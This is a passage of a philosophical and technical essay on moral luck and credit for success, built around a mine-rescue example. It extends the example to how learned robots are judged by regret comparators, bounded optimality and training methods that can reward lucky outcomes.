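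The rescuer who followed the foreman's guess is in a similar position. Following a foreman's tip normally saves miners because foremen normally know where the miners are. This foreman didn't know, so the usual reason such tips work can't explain why she saved all ten.

It is harder to say how robust a connection has to be. If any increase in the chance of success were enough, even someone who blocks a shaft on a hunch would deserve some credit, because guessing raises the chance of saving all ten from 0 to ½. Requiring that the way of acting usually succeeds would exclude the guesser, but it would also exclude some agents who seem to deserve credit. Suppose that 5 in 100 patients recover from a disease without treatment and 30 in 100 recover with a certain drug. If the drug never prevents a recovery, 25 of those 30 patients recover because of it. A doctor who chooses the drug fails more often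 than the guesser, but when a patient recovers, the cure is probably her doing.

One difference is that the doctor's way of choosing favours drugs that work over drugs that don't, while the guesser's favours neither shaft. Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't draw this distinction or set a threshold, but she does say that even the best feasible way of acting is sometimes not connected robustly enough to success, as when someone on a ship in a storm throws a life raft overboard at random, hoping it will help. If the raft reaches a swimmer, we can praise the throw without treating the rescue as an achievement.

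### Sosa's accurate, adroit and apt shots

Sosa assesses performances in a similar way. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests her competence, and apt if it hits the target because of her competence. Suppose one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Similarly, the rescuer who follows the foreman's lucky guess chooses well and succeeds, but doesn't deserve credit for the success.

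Sosa thinks of a competence as a disposition to succeed. This fits the first mine badly, because blocking neither shaft is certain to fall short of the best result. His defenders could change the target from saving all ten miners to saving at least nine. Blocking neither shaft would then be accurate, adroit and apt, and it seems right to give the rescuer credit for the nine. But we chose nine by looking at what she could reliably achieve. If blocking neither shaft saved only four, a target of nine would again favour guessing, while a target of four would favour blocking neither, even though guessing saves five on average. To set a sensible target, we first have to compare her feasible ways of choosing, which a feasibilist does anyway.

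### Kant's shopkeeper and moral worth

An act has moral worth if it is right and its rightness is to the agent's credit. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives his customers the correct change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper reliably does the right thing, but his act has no moral worth. He would cheat if cheating paid better, so it is luck that his interests and his duty coincide.

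In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly gives the example of Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen. Flaubert writes of her "indulging" in charity and doesn't admire her for it. Philosophers mostly agree that such people lack the right motive, but disagree about what the right motive is.

Arpaly thinks an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not the agent believes these are moral reasons. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits 2010) defends a similar view, on which the agent's motivating reasons must coincide with the reasons that justify the act. So someone who gives money to relieve a famine can deserve credit without thinking about duty, and Huckleberry Finn can deserve it even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

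Sliwa, in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, argues instead that moral worth requires an agent to be motivated by a concern for doing what is right and by the knowledge that the act is right. She describes Jean, whose friend has missed the bus to an important meeting. Jean drives her there to spare her embarrassment. Sliwa thinks this is the right thing to do, but that Jean does the right thing by a fluke, even though it is no fluke that she spares her friend embarrassment. If someone else had urgently needed Jean's help, the same motive could have led her to do wrong. Zoë Johnson King also thinks that moral worth requires a concern for rightness, but she requires only that the agent do the right thing deliberately, which takes a belief that the act is right, not knowledge.

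A common objection is that good people care about their friends and about hunger, not about rightness as such. In *One Desire Too Many*, Nathan Howard compares wanting to do right for its own sake with wanting a cheap plastic trophy without caring whether you are the champion. He accepts that a concern for rightness can help when our other good motives are too weak, but denies that moral worth requires it.

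Howard replies that Sliwa, in the case of Jean, assumes Jean's motive would stay the same if her circumstances changed. Suppose Jean's car had broken down and she could help only by stealing another. If she would have stolen it, that seems to reduce her credit for the lift she actually gave. But if she would have stayed at home, the fact that sparing her friend embarrassment wouldn't have justified a theft doesn't reduce her credit. Howard compares her with a footballer who scores with a brilliant volley. If the ball had landed a centimetre to the left, the same kick would have missed, but the player would have kicked differently, so the goal wasn't a fluke.

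Howard imagines a footballer who makes great plays while thinking only about getting the ball into the net, and who is too humble to believe the plays are great. By analogy, Jean could reliably do right without thinking about rightness. But people can act wrongly for years without noticing, whereas footballers find out straight away whether the ball went in. Sliwa could say that Jean needs a concern for rightness to notice when something matters more than her friend's embarrassment. Howard admits that this is the central issue in the debate. He suggests that Jean might have a second-order desire to *want* to do what is right. This would explain why she changes course, but it also concedes some of what Sliwa wanted.

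Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, also defends the view that credit comes from acting for the reasons that make an act right, and appeals to conditional reasons to show that such acts aren't accidental. Cunningham, in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, objects that Arpaly's kind of view gives credit to people who make serious moral mistakes, and that Sliwa's kind is too restrictive. He proposes instead that people deserve credit when they know how to respond to reasons. On this proposal, as on Howard's, whether Jean deserves credit depends largely on whether Jean would have responded well if the reasons had been different.

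### Texting the rabbi

*Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* raises a problem for anyone who thinks credit requires knowledge. Two people text a wise rabbi to ask what is right. The rabbi answers one of them, and a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone answers the other, giving the same advice by chance. Both do the right thing, but only the one who heard from the rabbi knows that it is right. The paper argues that their acts have the same moral worth.

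The example also raises a problem for the explanatory account. Asking the rabbi normally leads people to do right because the rabbi is wise, and his wisdom had nothing to do with the thief's answer. So on this account, the person who heard from the thief succeeded by luck, like the rescuer who followed the foreman's guess. If the two acts have the same moral worth, moral worth doesn't require success that is non-lucky in this sense.

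We can partly avoid the conflict by praising both people equally for how they acted, since each asked a good adviser and followed the advice. The paper's verdict seems right if moral worth measures this praise, but the two cases seem different if it measures credit for getting the answer right. The foreman's guess supports separating praise from credit, because if we found out that he had been guessing, we would think the rescuer had been lucky but wouldn't think any less of her.

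Isserow (2019) argues in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* that two attractive ideas about moral worth conflict. The first is that people never deserve praise for acts that are right by accident. The second is that what someone would have done in other circumstances doesn't determine the worth of what they actually did. She thinks a right act is non-accidental only if the person would also have acted rightly in other circumstances, so we can't keep both ideas without reconsidering which kind of accident matters. Howard seems to give up the second idea, since he judges Jean's lift partly by whether she would have stolen a car.

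Lasonen-Aarnio also has to consider other circumstances, but only to find out where the agent's actual way of acting would lead. If Jean is kind today but might easily have been in a selfish mood, she doesn't lose credit for the selfish way of acting, because she never exercised it. This keeps part of the second idea.

### Does the worry assume objectivism?

Howard also argues that Jean's act looks accidental only if we judge it by the facts and not by her information. Suppose that an act is right when it is right relative to the agent's information. He then argues roughly as follows:

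1. If Jean's information gives her a decisive moral reason to help, it also gives her enough reason to believe that helping is right.
2. If she has enough reason to believe this, and she responds to the reasons she has, it is no fluke that she does the right thing.
3. If she doesn't have enough reason to believe it, then by 1, helping wasn't right relative to her information, so she didn't do the right thing by fluke.

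Howard concludes that Sliwa's argument presupposes an objectivist standard of right action, and that every argument for perspectivism therefore counts against her reason for requiring a concern for rightness. Views like Markovits's are compatible with either standard, which Howard considers an advantage.

This seems correct about ordinary cases like Jean's, but it doesn't show that a perspectivist can ignore accidentally right acts. Howard himself points out that if Jean gave her friend a lift only so that she could use the carpool lane, her doing right would be a fluke, even relative to her information.

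The first step also fails for some perspectivist standards. If the forgetful rescuer in Another Mining Disaster ought to maximise expected value, she ought to choose A, but she doesn't have enough reason to believe that, so she could do the right thing only by fluke, even relative to her own information. Howard claims only that people can *normally* detect what their information supports, and he suggests that a similar argument would work with whichever principle is correct. A perspectivist could say she ought to choose the safe option C, but would then have to give up the simple rule of maximising expected value.

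### Can someone meet the feasibility standard by luck?

Lasonen-Aarnio criticises other standards because people can sometimes meet them only by luck, so her own standard, "exercise the best feasible disposition", needs to avoid the same problem. She argues that it does. Suppose that D is the best feasible disposition and an agent exercises D. How good a disposition is depends systematically on the agent's situation and the world, so it is no fluke that D is the best. It is therefore no fluke that the agent, by exercising D, exercises the best feasible disposition.

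**Good conduct by chance.** One could object that the agent might exercise D only by chance. Suppose a rescuer tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the foreman's tip (heads) or defy it (tails). The coin lands heads, so she happens to do what a sensible rescuer would do. Lasonen-Aarnio could reply that the rescuer's disposition was to obey the coin, not to follow the tip. If following the tip scores 9.5 and defying it scores 0.5, obeying the coin scores ½ × 9.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 5, so she didn't meet the standard.

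The objection is stronger if the agent does exercise the good disposition. Imagine a rescuer who usually ignores advice but listens today because she is in an unusually good mood. She hears the tip, trusts it and acts on it as a sensible person would. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks credit for a success depends on the disposition the person actually exercised, even if they could easily have exercised a worse one. We gave the same verdict about the archer and the gust, and it is plausible here too. The rescuer may still be lucky to have been in a good mood, but that is luck in her circumstances or character, which feasibilism isn't meant to remove.

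A perspectivist might object that this makes the standard too easy to defend. If choosing A maximises expected value, then it is no fluke that the rescuer maximises expected value by choosing A. The perspectivist might then ask why she needs a reliable way of picking A if she doesn't need a reliable way of picking a good disposition.

The best answer seems to be that people choose acts *by* exercising dispositions, so we can always ask whether the disposition behind an act tends to produce acts that meet the standard. People don't usually choose a disposition by exercising another one, and if we demanded a reliable method for selecting each disposition, we would also need a reliable method for selecting that method. This is a good reason to stop at dispositions, but a perspectivist who doesn't accept the explanatory account of credit needn't accept this reason.

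**Contingent facts about what is normal.** Lasonen-Aarnio's other test concerns the cases we use to score dispositions. The rescuer's disposition to follow a foreman's tip would no longer be the best one if enough foremen took bribes, so it could seem to be a fluke that it is the best.

Lasonen-Aarnio replies that something can depend systematically on other facts even if those facts could easily have been different. People in the district might easily have missed their vaccinations, but since they had them, it is no fluke that few caught Covid. The word "table" could easily have meant something slightly different if people had used it differently, but it is no fluke that it means what it does. In the same way, the honesty of foremen explains why following their tips is best.

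This reply is less convincing if the rescuer would follow tips however dishonest the foremen were. It isn't a fluke that her habit is best, but the explanation is the foremen's honesty rather than anything about her, just as the child's cake is edible because of her father. Lasonen-Aarnio can answer that the rescuer, unlike the child, would have fallen short if she had acted differently. But we counted it against the guesser that her choice would have failed if the miners had been in the other shaft. To avoid counting it against the rescuer that her habit would be bad among dishonest foremen, Lasonen-Aarnio has to hold the foremen's honesty fixed while varying the miners' location.

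This is partly justified, since miners' locations vary from one flood to the next and the general honesty of foremen doesn't. But it means her claim to have escaped the problem of luck depends on which facts we hold fixed. She has a good argument that agents need much less luck to meet her standard than to meet "choose the best" or "maximise expected value", but a weaker argument that they never need any.

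### A test for judges

Someone judging whether a success is to an agent's credit can ask these questions:

1. What exactly was the success? Saving all ten miners and saving at least nine can get different answers.
2. How did the agent act, described only in terms of differences the agent could respond to?
3. Would acting in that way still tend to succeed if other details changed, such as which shaft the miners were in?
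4. Would success have been less likely if the agent had acted differently?
5. Did the way of acting lead to success this time by its usual route?
6. For moral credit, did the agent act for the reasons that made the act right, and would the agent have stopped if something more important had come up?

If the answer to 3, 4 or 5 is no, the success wasn't to the agent's credit, though the agent may still have chosen well. Leaving motives aside, these are the results for four rescuers:

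| What the rescuer does | Did she choose well? | Miners saved | Is the result to her credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the right shaft on a hunch | No | 10 | No, because of question 3 |
| Blocks neither shaft, with no further information | Yes | 9 | Yes |
| Blocks the shaft the miners name by telephone | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| Follows a foreman's tip that was a lucky guess | Yes | 10 | No, because of question 5 |

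A mine company should decide whom to send to the next flood based on whether each rescuer chose well. It would have no reason to prefer the rescuer with the telephone to the one who trusted the foreman, because neither could have chosen better with the information she had.

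## Choose what a learned agent is compared with

Suppose the mine company replaces its rescuers with a robot trained on simulated floods. In a test flood, the robot blocks neither shaft and saves nine miners. The company could count this as a perfect result or as one death too many, depending on what it compares the robot with.

Engineers train such robots by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes how it acts to get more reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In the mine, the robot can block shaft A, block shaft B or block neither, and its reward is the number of miners saved. The reward depends on both the robot's action and the state of the mine, which here is just the miners' location.

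A problem is partially observable if the agent's observations contain only part of the information about the state. A policy that could see into the shafts would earn 10 in every flood. Without that information, the best policy is to block neither shaft, which earns 9, while guessing which shaft to block averages 5.

### Regret

The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of a comparator, which is another policy or result. The word doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, use an agent that can see the state as the comparator:

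regret(b, π) = v̄(b) − v(b, π)

Here π is the policy and b is the agent's belief, the probability it gives to each state. v(b, π) is the policy's expected reward, and v̄(b) is the expected reward of an agent that sees the state and acts on it. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, v̄ is ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. So blocking neither shaft has a regret of 10 − 9 = 1, and guessing has a regret of 10 − 5 = 5.

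Training cannot reduce the regret of 1 per flood, because the miners are in a new place each time. Over a thousand floods, the best policy for an agent that cannot see where they are will accumulate a regret of 1,000.

Regret against an all-seeing agent is more useful when the hidden fact stays the same and the agent can discover it. Hirling and colleagues study a gambler who chooses between two coins without knowing which is better. If one coin wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, an all-seeing gambler would have a 0.7 chance of winning each toss. An ignorant gambler has a 0.5 chance on the first toss, a regret of 0.2. The result of that toss makes the gambler 70% confident about which coin is better, so the chance of winning the second toss is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the regret falls to 0.12. Hirling and colleagues show that in symmetric problems like this one, a gambler who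 weighs immediate regret against information can keep total regret below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

In the mine, we could instead compare each policy with the best policy without sight. Blocking neither shaft then has a regret of 0, and guessing has a regret of 4.

Both comparators rank the two policies the same way, because each subtracts both scores from the same number. The choice matters when the company sets a pass mark or compares robots that work in different conditions. Suppose one robot works in mines with telephones, where it could save all ten miners, and saves 9.2 on average. Another works in mines without telephones and saves 9. Against an all-seeing agent, the first robot has a regret of 0.8 and the second a regret of 1, so the first looks better. Against the best policy possible in its own mines, the first still has a regret of 0.8, but the second has none.

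### Bounded optimality

A robot may lack time and computing power as well as sight. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed comparing an agent with the best program its machine can run, and contrasted this standard with three better-known ideals.

A perfectly rational agent always maximises expected utility given what it has observed. It needn't know everything, but it must calculate instantly, so in Another Mining Disaster it would repeat the forgotten calculation.

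Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually reach the answer that was right when it started thinking. A chess program with this property will choose the correct move, but could take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of calculation and action for each decision. But choosing the best calculation also takes time, and may be harder than the original problem.

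Russell and Subramanian avoid these problems by optimising the whole program. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and **E** a class of environments. The bounded-optimal program is:

l* = the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, **E**)

V(l, M, **E**) = p(E₁) × V(l, M, E₁) + … + p(Eₙ) × V(l, M, Eₙ)

Each p is the probability of an environment, and each V on the right is the utility of everything that happens when machine M runs program l in that environment. For a perfectly rational agent, we would maximise over every way of turning observations into actions, but here we maximise only over those that some program can carry out on M in time. Russell and Subramanian call these "feasible" and distinguish them from computable ones, for which a program only has to produce the right output eventually.

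One of their examples shows why the most accurate procedure isn't always the best. Suppose a deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds. One procedure takes five seconds and has quality 0.5, while another takes seven seconds and has quality 0.7. The faster procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slower one finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

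They also simulated a machine that reads postcodes and has to sort each letter before the next arrives. At about six letters a minute, an optimised sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same computing power. So a designer who had compared the machine only with single procedures would have set the standard too low.

Their theory also covers some learned programs. If learning brings each procedure's quality to within ε of the best available and estimates those qualities to within δ, the resulting program's value will probably be within ε + 2δ of the best program's. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, the shortfall will probably be at most 0.05.

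A finite set of programs must contain a best one, but it is usually hard to find. Russell and Subramanian, for example, don't claim to know the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. They therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets the average-case version if, for some number k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster or larger as any program does on the original machine. In one example, a general-purpose program needs a machine four times as fast. If k were in the millions, a program could meet the standard and still perform badly on the machine we have.

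### Resource rationality

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. According to *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), we can understand human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the cognitive strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources, and says this definition draws on Russell and Subramanian's framework.

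Russell and Subramanian start with a known machine and look for a good program, whereas Lieder wants to explain the biases that people have. We don't have a specification of the human mind. If we inferred its limits from people's mistakes, we could make almost any mistake look like the best use of limited resources. To avoid this, we need independent evidence of the limits, such as how long a calculation takes.

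Resource rationality may also be less demanding than feasibilism. Lasonen-Aarnio counts an error as a shortfall if people can sometimes notice and correct it. The same error could be rational on Lieder's definition if avoiding it would usually take more time and effort than it was worth.

### A message the robot can't keep

The mine example shows how an agent can receive useful information without being able to use it. Suppose the robot hears a radio message that names the miners' shaft and is right 95% of the time. The robot has to wait an hour for the sandbags, and it has no memory to store the message in. When the sandbags arrive, it observes only the rising water.

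If the robot could follow the message, it would earn 9.5 on average, like the rescuer who follows the foreman's tip. But its choice can't depend on what the message said, so the best policy it can use is still to block neither shaft, which earns 9.

Most research on partially observable problems defines the best policy as one that can use everything the agent has observed so far. By this standard, the robot should earn 9.5. Researchers also study memoryless policies, which depend only on the latest observation. If the robot is compared only with these, 9 is a perfect score. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) discusses memoryless policies and ones that use a short window of past observations. It cites a proof by Yu and Bertsekas that policies with a finite history can come as close as we like to the best deterministic policy. In this mine, the window only needs to include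 the message.

A perspectivist could reply that the message is no longer part of the robot's perspective when it acts, so perspectivism also implies that it should block neither shaft. That is right if we judge the robot by what is in its memory at the time. But suppose the robot stores a recording of the message and needs two hours to turn it into words. The information is then in its memory when the sandbags arrive, yet the best policy it can use still earns 9. A perspectivist would have to say that information doesn't count as available until the robot has processed it, which makes availability depend on what the robot can feasibly do.

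We should also be careful about what we call infeasible. If the robot could drive toward the named shaft as soon as it heard the message, it could use its position an hour later to decide which shaft to block. This would let it remember the message without internal memory, and we should then expect it to earn 9.5.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar task called T-Maze. The agent learns at the start of a corridor whether the reward is up or down at the far end, and must remember this when it gets there. The paper defines a task as memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. The radio task meets this condition because the robot would earn half a life more per flood if it could remember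 the message.

### What each comparator costs

These are the regrets of blocking neither shaft and of guessing, measured against five comparators in the radio case:

| Comparator | Its average reward | Regret of blocking neither | Regret of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy that sees the miners | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| A policy that remembers the message | 9.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| The best policy without memory | 9 | 0 | 4 |
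| The best policy that takes each action at least 10% of the time | 8.2 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| The best policy that always blocks a shaft, without memory | 5 | −4 | 0 |

A comparator that uses facts the agent can't discover makes good agents look bad. If the company measured regret against the all-seeing comparator and rejected every robot with an average above ½, it would reject the best policy the robot can use. The effect is worse if the company judges the robot on a single flood, because a correct guess has no regret, while blocking neither shaft has a regret of 1.

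Tao and colleagues describe three versions of the game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid. In the first, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In the second, it sees a record of every hit and miss. In the third, it also sees the ships. They use the first version as a floor and the other two as possible ceilings, but they describe the best result with full sight as "oftentimes unachievable". In their tests, they use a ceiling based on the best policy for an agent that reasons from its own shots.

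A ceiling can also be too low if it comes from a trained agent. In some simulated walking tasks, agents that had memory but observed only joint positions did better than memoryless agents that observed the full state. Tao and colleagues attribute such results to differences in the kind of neural network and other training details. If a designer had used the trained full-state agent as the comparator, the agent with less information would have had negative regret.

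**Weak policy classes.** Researchers often compare a learning agent only with policies of a certain kind, partly because this makes guarantees easier to prove. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) reviews several examples. Some work compares agents with memoryless policies that take every action with at least some minimum probability, and other work uses belief-based policies that also have such a minimum. The paper itself compares its agent with the best policies for the partially observable problem.

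These guarantees can look identical. If total regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of decisions, average regret approaches zero. With a total of exactly √T, for example, the average after 10,000 decisions would be 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01. But how well the agent performs also depends on the comparator. Suppose each of the three actions in the mine must have a probability of at least 10%. The best memoryless policy then blocks neither shaft 80% of the time and saves an average of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 miners. An agent could reach zero regret against this class and still lose, on average, eighty more miners per hundred floods than one that always blocked neither shaft. If the class contained only policies that always block a shaft, even guessing would have no regret.

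**Worst cases.** A designer can also judge a policy by its largest expected regret in any situation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training that tries to minimize this number. They usually assume that the policy can observe which situation it is in. For partially observable problems, they adjust their guarantee to allow for the least regret that any policy can achieve, which is 1 in the first mine.

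How cautious this approach is depends on what counts as a situation. Suppose the robot can follow a foreman's tip that is right 95% of the time. If a flood with a false tip counts as a separate situation, following the tip has a worst-case regret of 10 and blocking neither shaft has a worst-case regret of 1. The approach then favours blocking neither, even though this loses half a life more per flood on average than following the tip. If the situations differ only in where the miners are, and the foreman is wrong 5% of the time in each, following the tip has an expected regret of 0.5 in every situation and is the better choice.

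A policy's lowest reward can be less informative than its highest regret. If nobody could be saved in one possible flood, every policy would have a lowest reward of 0, so we couldn't use it to tell blocking neither shaft from guessing. Highest regret could still distinguish them, because every policy has a regret of 0 in that flood. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find that training a policy to maximize its lowest reward has a related weakness when even the best policy earns little in some situations.

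**Opponents who react.** A comparator's score may have to reflect how other people would have responded to it. Suppose a saboteur controls the tips and lies whenever the robot followed the previous one. If the robot followed every tip, all but the first would be false and would earn it nothing. But if it always blocks neither shaft, every tip will be true, so in hindsight it will seem that the robot could have earned 10 per flood by following them.

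*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) measures policy regret, which takes such reactions into account. By this measure, a robot that never blocks either shaft has no regret compared with always following tips. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent's total policy regret can grow as slowly as √T, ignoring some smaller factors, against opponents who react only to its recent policies. It also cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang (2025), which shows that without some smoothness condition, average policy regret may never approach zero.

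**The agent's own situations.** Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue for judging agents on the situations they find themselves in rather than against an "optimal, unrealizable sequence of actions". They consider agents that never stop learning in a world too complex for any of them to represent fully. From each situation the agent reaches, they ask how much more reward it would have received by changing its policy in some systematic way, such as replacing it with one fixed policy.

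This comes close to a feasibilist comparator, because the alternative policies use only the agent's own representation of its history. A robot whose representation left out the radio message would have no regret for failing to follow it. But Bowling and Elelimy accept that their measure can't rank agents, because different agents reach different situations. For example, a robot that drove into a tunnel it couldn't leave would have no regret from then on, because no policy could save anyone once the robot was inside. The measure would need a separate check on how the robot got into the tunnel.

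### How far the parallel with feasibilism holds

No published work seems to compare feasibilism with bounded optimality, but the two standards are closely related. In both, we list the feasible ways of choosing, average each one's results over a range of cases, and judge an agent against the one with the best average. The feasibilist score and Russell and Subramanian's formula are both weighted sums.

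| | Feasibilism | Bounded optimality |
|---|---|---|
| What we compare | Dispositions | Programs |
| What limits the list | Mostly what human minds can do in the situation | What one machine can run |
| How we weight the cases | By how normal they are | By their probability |
| What we score | The success of the choice or belief | The utility of everything that follows |

Russell and Subramanian compare their move from judging actions to judging programs with the move in ethics from act utilitarianism, which judges individual acts, to rule utilitarianism, which judges general policies. They also mention Daniel Dennett's "Moral First Aid Manual", which looks for good decision procedures rather than ideal decisions.

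*Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (Murray, 2017) seems to be the published work that most closely connects moral luck with machines. Murray argues that we shouldn't judge an artificial agent's behaviour morally wrong because of factors outside its control. He also compares the Stoics' Ideal Sage, a perfectly wise person whom nobody can fully match, to an optimal algorithm. An agent that can't use that algorithm should approximate it, and may be able to calculate how close it comes. In the mine, blocking neither shaft saves nine miners, 90% of the ten that a sage who could see them would save. Murray's proposal is therefore closer to comparing the agent with an all-seeing one and excusing the shortfall than to choosing a feasible comparator. He also wants to judge an agent by its internal states and virtues, which Russell and Subramanian leave aside.

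The parallel does not hold when an agent has unusual limits. Lasonen-Aarnio compares people with what human beings can generally do, so a tired rescuer falls short even if she does her best. A robot with a faulty processor can be bounded-optimal if it runs the best program for that processor. To get the feasibilist verdict, we would have to compare it with a working robot of the same model.

The two standards can also differ on how to treat side effects, such as the telephones the mine company installs after a failed rescue. If a designer's utility function counts everyone the telephones later save, the bounded-optimal program may let the miners now in danger drown. The designer could leave those later lives out, as a feasibilist can, but has to decide this before training starts.

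A robot doesn't deserve praise just because it runs the best feasible program. Someone else chose the program, or the training that produced it, and it isn't clear that the robot has the kind of motives that matter for moral worth. We can use bounded optimality to judge how good the robot's policy is without settling whether the robot deserves praise.

### Adding memory and sensors

A moral judge usually has to take a person's abilities as given, but a designer can change what is feasible for a robot. Suppose the radio robot guesses instead of blocking neither shaft. We can divide its regret of 5 against the all-seeing comparator into three parts:

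- It loses 9 − 5 = 4 because it doesn't use the best policy available to it.
- It loses 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 because it has no memory.
- It loses 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 because the message is sometimes wrong and it can't see the miners.

More training could eliminate only the loss of 4. Enough memory to store one word would save another fifty miners in every hundred floods, if the robot learned to use it. A camera in each shaft, or a telephone, could save fifty more. The company therefore has a reason to keep the all-seeing comparator when it decides what equipment to buy, even though it would be the wrong one for judging the robot's policy.

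Adding equipment also changes the standard. Once the robot can store the message, blocking neither shaft has a regret of 0.5 against the robot's best feasible policy, up from zero. If the company kept the old comparator of 9, it might not notice that the robot was ignoring its new memory.

A designer who chooses the machine can't excuse every failure by saying that the robot did the best it could. If a robot without memory blocks neither shaft and a miner drowns, its policy may still have been the best possible for that machine. But if the company knew about the radio messages and left out the memory to save a little money, we can still criticise that decision.

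## Avoid training signals that reward luck

The company can choose a sensible comparator and still train a robot to gamble. In the first mine, a robot trained on the average result of each choice will learn to block neither shaft. But some training methods don't use that average, and others use a reward that leaves out the harm a bad guess does.

### Learning from the best results

Suppose the company has records of 300 floods in which rescuers chose at random:

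| Choice | Ten saved | Nine saved | None saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Block B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Block neither | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the robot were trained to imitate only the best rescues, in which all ten miners were saved, it would save an average of five. All 100 records of these rescues show someone blocking a shaft, so the robot would learn to block each shaft half the time. A million more records wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. If the robot imitated the records of nine saved miners instead, it would always save nine.

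Some systems that learn from fixed sets of records have this problem. Decision Transformer (2021), a well-known example, learns to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. The user then asks for a high reward, and the system takes the action it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that such a system can reliably deliver the requested result only if that result doesn't depend on chance events in the environment.

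The simplest test has three actions. One always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If people chose at random, a third of the training records with a reward of 1 come from that gamble. A system trained on these records and asked for a reward of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17.

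Paster and colleagues also used a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, and Connect Four against an opponent who failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the Connect Four records came from a player who always used that column, which was a poor strategy unless the opponent failed to block it. These are the best average scores of three methods, where 1 is the highest possible:

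| Task | Asking for a high reward | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, this system couldn't average more than 0.2 in Connect Four. In another test, twenty times as much data didn't improve its performance.

Conservative Q-Learning estimates the average value of each action, so unlucky results count as well as lucky ones. Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER, which sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond to an action. It then replaces each record's result with the average for its group. In the mine, the groups could be the three choices, with averages of 5, 5 and 9. No record would then be labelled 10, and a robot asked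 for 9 would block neither shaft. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to technical settings.

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object that ESPER doesn't allow for random rewards and can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average reward. Their method summarises the later part of each record in a code. The code can contain information about the agent's later actions, but not about rewards or events that the agent's history and actions leave to chance. The system estimates the average reward for each of many codes and acts on the one with the highest estimate. Given a choice between a certain reward of 10 and a 1% chance of 100, it should therefore value the gamble at 1, not 100.

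Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates match the average rewards the agent will actually get if the records reflect the real environment and the training makes no errors. Real training does make errors, so they also tested the method in experiments. One used records of people playing two slot machines. The better machine paid out 90% of the time but got only 10% of the plays, while the other paid out 10% of the time and got 90% of the plays. Each machine accounted for half of the wins, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, so a system that imitated the wins used both equally. The new method learned to use the better machine.

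Developers now often train language models instead through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes this method as widely adopted for complex reasoning. Training aims to maximise the average reward over the model's own attempts, so lucky answers count only as often as they occur. This avoids the mistake of imitating only successful attempts, but the reward can still favour guessing.

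The company could check for this problem by asking the robot for different results and comparing each request with what the robot delivers. If it saves nine when asked for nine but averages five when asked for ten, it has probably learned from lucky rescues.

### Copying a teacher who can see more

Suppose the company instead trains the robot to copy a simulated teacher that can see into the shafts. The teacher always blocks the correct shaft and saves all ten miners. The robot can't see into the shafts, so all floods look the same to it, and the teacher blocks A in half of them and B in the other half. The robot learns to block each shaft half the time and again saves an average of five miners. It never learns to leave both shafts open, because the teacher never needs to.

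In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) define the imitation gap as the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy the student learns. They prove that a student who imitates as well as possible chooses each action with the teacher's average probability of choosing it, over all the situations that look the same to the student. In the mine, such a student blocks A with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

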